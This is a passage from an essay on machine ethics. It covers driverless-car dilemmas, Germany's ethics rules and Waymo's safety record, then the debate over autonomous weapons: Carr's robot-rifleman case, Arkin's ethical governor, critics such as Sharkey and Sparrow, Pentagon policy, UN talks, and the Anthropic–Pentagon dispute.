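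The game's results are good evidence for Carr's claim that people disagree, though the agreement on the main points is just as striking. They are a poor guide to how a car should behave, because the players were volunteers, many of them young men, and they knew for certain who would die in each case. Brooks pointed out that real cars can't tell nuns from robbers, and that robbers might dress as nuns. Ganesh reports, from interviews with engineers and philosophers, that the game was meant only to provoke thought. Ganesh also thinks this kind of dilemma has narrowed the debate by encouraging the idea that a programmer can build fine-grained moral decisions into a car.

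Ganesh also describes an artwork that makes fun of this approach. An electric fan that can't determine which of two people to cool sends the question to a paid online worker. One worker picked the heavier person, reasoning that fat people sweat more. Neither the worker nor the people who played the Moral Machine had to live with their decisions.

Germany's government appointed an ethics commission instead. Its twenty rules, published in June 2017, require a car to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. They forbid it to choose between people by age, sex or physical condition, so a car that followed the Moral Machine's players in favouring the young would break the rules. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles made the main points binding. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must put human life first, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it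 must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The rules partly settle Carr's cases. Any real risk of injury to the passenger counts against braking for the beagle, but if only the car's bodywork is at stake, the rules don't settle how much the dog's life should count. On the bridge, the car may not favour the children for being young. The commission said that programming a car to reduce the number of people injured "may be justifiable", which might allow the car to swerve. But it also said that true dilemmas depend too much on the details to have a standard answer, so the carmaker would still have to make some of the decisions.

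None of this is neutral, since many people think a child's life should count for more than a very old person's. But a parliament made the decision in public, which is much closer to what Carr wanted than a decision by accountants. He had told Abbany in May 2016 that he still didn't think anyone was grappling with these issues, and Germany's commission began work that autumn.

### The record of driverless taxis

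Waymo compares its driverless taxis' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. By its count, the taxis had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 2 injury crashes that involved no other vehicle or person, compared with 72 expected.

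These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a similar pattern in a smaller sample. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer that caused injury. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 percent, and absent in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage.

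*Rise of the machines*, the institute's study, also reports in its abstract that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Cars that keep their distance and react quickly should have fewer such crashes, so the result supports the engineers' view of where the important choices lie. It doesn't refute Carr, who never predicted that driverless cars would crash more, but each crash that good driving prevents removes an occasion for the choice he worried about.

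A crash in January 2026 came fairly close to the bridge case. A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. It also said that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The agency asked about speed, as the engineers would have, and wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school at drop-off time.

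The closest case so far to that of Carr's dog is the death of KitKat, a cat that lived in a liquor store on 16th Street in San Francisco. A Waymo ran over KitKat outside the store late on 27 October 2025. In Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025), the company says that the cat "darted under our vehicle" as the car pulled away after stopping for passengers. Two witnesses told the paper that KitKat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds, then walked underneath. The OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the death to a failure to detect the cat under the car.

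If that is right, the car never weighed KitKat's life against anything. When Carr described his dog in 2012, he wrote that "surely" the car would know it was a living thing. KitKat's death looks more like the case of the Roomba and the cricket. The decisions that mattered were whether to put sensors under the car and how long it should wait after an animal disappears from view. In its statement, Waymo offered sympathy and a donation to an animal rights group but didn't say how its cars are supposed to treat animals. This omission supports Carr's complaint that the public doesn't know what companies have decided.

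Readers of Mission Local argued about whether a human driver would have done better. One doubted that many drivers check for animals in front of their rear tires before pulling out. Another took some comfort in the fact that every Waymo could be corrected at once. A third mentioned a Waymo that police in nearby San Bruno had stopped for an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the law required them to give it to the driver, and the car had none.

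The kind of fight that Finkelstein had described followed KitKat's death. About a week later, another Waymo hit a small dog that was off its leash. A San Francisco supervisor, a member of the city's legislature, called for a law to let voters decide whether robotaxis could operate locally, according to KQED's *San Francisco supervisor calls for robotaxi reform after Waymo kills neighborhood cat*. California's legislators had considered a bill in 2024 to let cities regulate driverless cars, but it did not become law, and state agencies kept the power to license them.

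## Robots that kill: Carr's doubts and the case for them

The Navy-funded report behind Carr's 2009 post on robot warriors argues that combat robots will have to learn from experience, to handle situations in war that their programmers didn't foresee. But this learning also makes the robots hard to trust in those situations. Lin and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict what such a robot would learn, because designers who could predict it would simply program the behaviour.

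Lin and colleagues thought military robots had one advantage, because soldiers already work under a written code. An American robot would follow the laws of war and its mission's rules of engagement, so its makers wouldn't have to settle what morality is. That is a better answer to "whose morality?" than any carmaker has, but it is incomplete because people dispute how the laws apply to particular cases, as Lin and colleagues admit. They recommended combining fixed rules with learning, and sending a robot only into situations its limited character could handle.

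Carr's own questions were about emotion. In a passage that Futurismic's *BattlefieldMorality2.0* reproduces, he wondered whether anyone can cleanly separate ethics from emotion, and whether a robot that learned morality from experience might also begin to feel things. He didn't answer these questions, but he complained that the report didn't address them, which is a little unfair. The report doesn't settle the matter either, but it describes emotion as one of the ways people notice what matters in a situation, and it says that the designer of a virtuous robot might have to give it emotions or something that works like them.

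The case for armed robots depends partly on their having no emotions, since a robot won't brutalise civilians to avenge a dead friend. But if soldiers also need pity to recognise when they shouldn't shoot, a robot without emotions lacks that restraint.

### "An algorithm is an algorithm"

By 2014 Carr had turned from robots with feelings to robots without them. *‘The Glass Cage’ is enlightening* (Hughey, 2014) quotes the main passage on weapons from chapter 8 of Carr's book. Carr writes that armed drones are much like cruise missiles, because a person still pulls the trigger, and that the big change will come when a computer does. He thought lethal autonomous robots had been technically feasible for quite some time. Because "an algorithm is an algorithm," he says, firing a weapon isn't really different to a computer from trading a stock or moving an e-mail to the spam folder.

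This is true of the mechanism, since a gun and a spam filter can both compare a score with a threshold. But "feasible" could describe a machine that can kill or one that can tell whom to kill, and these are very different. Landmines already kill without a computer. In *Book Review*, a discussion of the book, law professor Citron (2015) expects that countries will have to revise the laws of war once autonomous weapons are in use, and that the argument will be fiercer than the one over drone strikes.

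### The rifleman on the corner

Carr's most useful contribution to the subject is a hypothetical case he posed in 2012, in a comment on Rough Type. A robot rifleman guards a street corner in a city that its army is defending. It sees a man in civilian clothes behaving suspiciously, and calculates a 68 percent chance that he is an insurgent about to set off a bomb and a 32 percent chance that he is innocent. A personnel carrier with a dozen soldiers is coming down the street. There is no time to ask a human, so the robot must decide on its own whether to shoot.

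Assume that the bomb would kill all twelve soldiers, that a shot would certainly kill the man and stop the bomb, and that an insurgent's death counts for nothing. Holding fire then costs 0.68 × 12 = 8.16 soldiers' lives on average, while shooting costs 0.32 innocent lives. If killing an innocent person is W times as bad as losing a soldier, holding fire is right only when

0.32 × W > 8.16

which means that W must be more than 25.5.

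A robot that counts all these lives equally will therefore shoot, and it will do so even on much weaker evidence. With W at 1, it fires whenever the chance of a bomb is above one in thirteen, or about 8 percent, and at that level it kills about twelve innocent people for every bomber. Hardly anyone would want this robot on their own street, so most people must think that killing an innocent person is much worse than failing to save a soldier. Somebody who would let the robot fire at 68 percent but not at 50 percent puts W between 12 and 25.5. Most of us don't know our own figure, but the robot has to be given one, just as the car had to be given a value for the beagle.

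The law provides less guidance than Lin and colleagues hoped. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Thirty-two percent seems like a lot, but soldiers who waited for certainty would never fire.

Chet, the reader who compared Carr's car to a train, said the robot should tell the carrier to retreat and jam every radio signal that might set off the bomb. If the soldiers died anyway, the next version of the software would send its warning at 55 percent. This is sensible engineering, and a machine that isn't frightened may be better able to look for a third option. But if that option fails, Chet's robot lets the soldiers die, which is the right decision only if W is above 25.5.

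Carr acknowledged that requiring human approval doesn't get rid of the problem. He noted that a rule against any robot killing without human authorisation "in itself reflects a moral choice", which in this case might leave twelve people dead. He therefore can't object to autonomous weapons just because they contain somebody's moral choice, because the ban on them contains one too. He needs a further reason to prefer the human, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks the evidence about humans favours the robot.

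### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, of Georgia Tech, starts from how soldiers behave. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property when they didn't need to. Arkin says in Georgia Tech's *War's Remote-Control Future* (2011) that humans have "never been designed to operate under the combat conditions of today", and he doesn't think these were unusually bad people.

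A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can move closer or wait to be shot at before deciding that a person is hostile. It doesn't act out of revenge, and it doesn't ignore later evidence that contradicts its first impression, as frightened people do. Arkin asks for a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do, not a perfect one. Lin and colleagues adopted this standard, though they thought it seemed low.

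His ethical governor takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It is a separate piece of software between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the weapon itself. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack and passes on what the sensors have found out about the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the one on attacking people who have surrendered. A single violation blocks the attack.
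3. It then looks for an order in the rules of engagement that actually calls for force against this target. If there is none, the robot holds fire.
4. If the target passes both checks, the governor estimates the harm to civilians for each available weapon and firing position, and searches for the combination that would do the job with the least harm.
5. It weighs that harm against the target's military importance, which people have set in advance. If even the best option does too much harm, the governor blocks it.

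Arkin tested this in a simulation based on a real episode. In 2006 an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and the Americans held fire because their rules forbade attacks on cemeteries. The simulated governor also blocked the attack.

He also designed an "ethical adaptor" for use after an attack. It compares the damage done with the damage the governor estimated, and if the result is worse, it raises a number that Arkin calls guilt. As the number passes set limits, the robot loses the use of its weapons, the most destructive first, until the mission ends. Arkin left out fear and revenge but included a substitute for guilt. This partly answers Carr's question from 2009, because it suggests that a machine may need the function of an emotion without the feeling. But the adaptor responds only after somebody is dead, whereas pity sometimes makes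 a soldier hesitate before firing, over something that no rule mentions.

Arkin's account of atrocities also gives too little weight to those committed calmly. *Crimes of Dispassion* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared after the atomic bomb that people could take part "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they couldn't imagine. Officials organized much of the twentieth century's mass killing through routine office work. Arkin's governor would stop a robot from carrying out a massacre, but a government that wanted one could buy robots without the governor. It can't remove soldiers' consciences in the same way, and soldiers sometimes refuse to take part.

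### Sharkey, Sparrow and Heyns

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, criticizes step 1 of the governor. The governor can apply its rules perfectly and still approve a massacre if the sensor data misidentifies wedding guests as fighters. In Arkin's simulation, the software didn't have to identify the men as Taliban or the field as a cemetery. Lin and colleagues imagine a future robot that estimates how many combatants are inside a house from sound, heat and ground movements. Those signals might reveal how many people are inside, but not which of them are fighters.

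Machines recognise objects far better now than when Sharkey first made this argument, so part of it is out of date. Identifying an insurgent is harder, because he may look exactly like everyone else and is a target because of what he intends to do. Carr's rifleman case credits the machine with more ability than Sharkey would, because Carr accepts its 68 percent estimate and asks what it should do next.

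The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that soldiers may fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths they cause. Suppose a robot that learns for itself bombs troops who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, the commander couldn't control what it did, and a machine can't be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* summarizes the worry as there being no one to punish.

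The obvious reply is that a commander who orders an artillery barrage can't control where every shell lands either, and we hold the commander responsible for taking the risk. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in the same history as long-range artillery and strategic bombing, which also distanced those who use force from those who suffer it, and denies that AI fundamentally changes the morality of war. That seems right for a weapon whose faults are known and measured. Sparrow's argument is stronger against the robots that worried Lin and colleagues, which learn things nobody predicted.

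Carr doesn't share Sparrow's view that responsibility disappears. He told Abbany almost the opposite: "somebody, somewhere is programming the machines".

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He objected instead that a killer owes the person killed a kind of recognition, as one human being to another, which a robot can't give. This objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, whether it insults the dead depends largely on convention, as Sparrow accepted. He still thought this was enough to justify a ban. But someone at risk of being killed might reasonably prefer the less respectful weapon if it was less likely to hit the wrong target.

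Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked countries in 2013 to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He doubted that machines should have the power of life and death even if they made fewer mistakes. Arkin also supported a moratorium, though not a permanent ban. He wanted countries to wait until tests proved that the robots did better than soldiers.

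Carr comes closest to Heyns in temperament. He told Abbany that we risk giving away "things we should keep for ourselves". But he didn't ask for a moratorium in that interview or in his 2012 comments, and he told Shank that people would have to work out how to give machines moral codes whether they liked it or not. He seems to have assumed that armies would build these weapons.

### What the Pentagon allows and what armies have used

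The Pentagon's directive of November 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't promise to keep a human in the loop, though people often say it does. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and then leave it to choose its targets. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but defensive systems that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attack are exempt from this review.

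The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding its principles for the ethical use of AI and keeping the phrase about appropriate judgment. The directive wouldn't by itself forbid Carr's rifleman, so officials would have to decide whether 68 percent was enough.

Weapons that fire by themselves predate this debate. The US Navy's Phalanx gun searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, decides to fire and checks whether it hit, all without an operator's help. Lin and colleagues also describe a South Korean sentry robot for the border with the North, with a machine gun that can fire automatically or under a soldier's control. The army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy, so the robot doesn't have to tell friend from foe. That presumption is the moral judgment, and it can be wrong because defectors also cross the border.

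Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, is closer to what the critics have in mind. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The most discussed case involving attacks on people is from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had helped hunt down retreating fighters the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that they had attacked without that link, or that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. In Ukraine, many drones now steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link, but usually after an operator has picked the target.

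According to a 2023 MIT Technology Review article, reposted as *Dentro de la desordenada ética de hacer la guerra con las máquinas*, intelligent weapons that fully replace human decisions had probably not yet been put to real use. Even where such weapons have been used since, nobody has published a record for them comparable to Waymo's crash record. Arkin's claim that robots could spare more civilians than soldiers do is still a reasonable hypothesis that hasn't been tested in the field. An army would also find it much harder than a taxi company to count its mistakes, because the people best placed to report them have often been killed or belong to the other side.

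### Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the delegates accepted a nonbinding text on limiting the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. They gave themselves until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, without saying whether it would be binding.

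Frustrated supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks there and three voted against, including Russia. The United States voted in favor that year but switched to no the next year. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but there still isn't one, and Heyns's moratorium never happened either.

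### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the argument over who sets a weapon's limits reached the American courts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October). A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

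Anthropic's stated reason was closer to Sharkey's than to Heyns's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is clear official support for Carr's point that a machine carries its maker's choices, but it doesn't show that the maker should get to choose. Unlike a company selling software to an army, a government answers to voters, at least in principle. But voters have had little say in this dispute, since the law leaves the question largely to the Pentagon and its contracts.

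### Minab

In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November, describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

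If Amodei is right about that, Minab wasn't the work of an autonomous weapon. It is relevant instead to Carr's older worry that people who check a machine's work stop checking carefully. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, so each had more than 86 seconds per target, but it is hard to see how every target could have had a careful, independent review.

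The best evidence for this worry comes from elsewhere. Hughey's review mentions a British study in which radiologists using software spotted the obvious tumours but missed subtler ones, apparently because they relied on the computer too much. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet and killed both crew after its software classified the jet as a missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

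Carr advises radiologists to look at an image themselves before consulting the software. The same practice would also suit an intelligence analyst studying a satellite photograph, because a building such as a school stays in place and the analyst has time to check. Carr told Shank that hospitals resist this practice because it takes a few extra minutes, and an army that wants to carry out a thousand strikes in a day will resist it more.

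But outdated information can lead to deadly mistakes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch the error still listed the embassy at its former address. The Minab strike may have been the same kind of mistake. To call it deference to machines, we would need to know that an analyst had reason to doubt the target but approved it anyway because the system had listed it.
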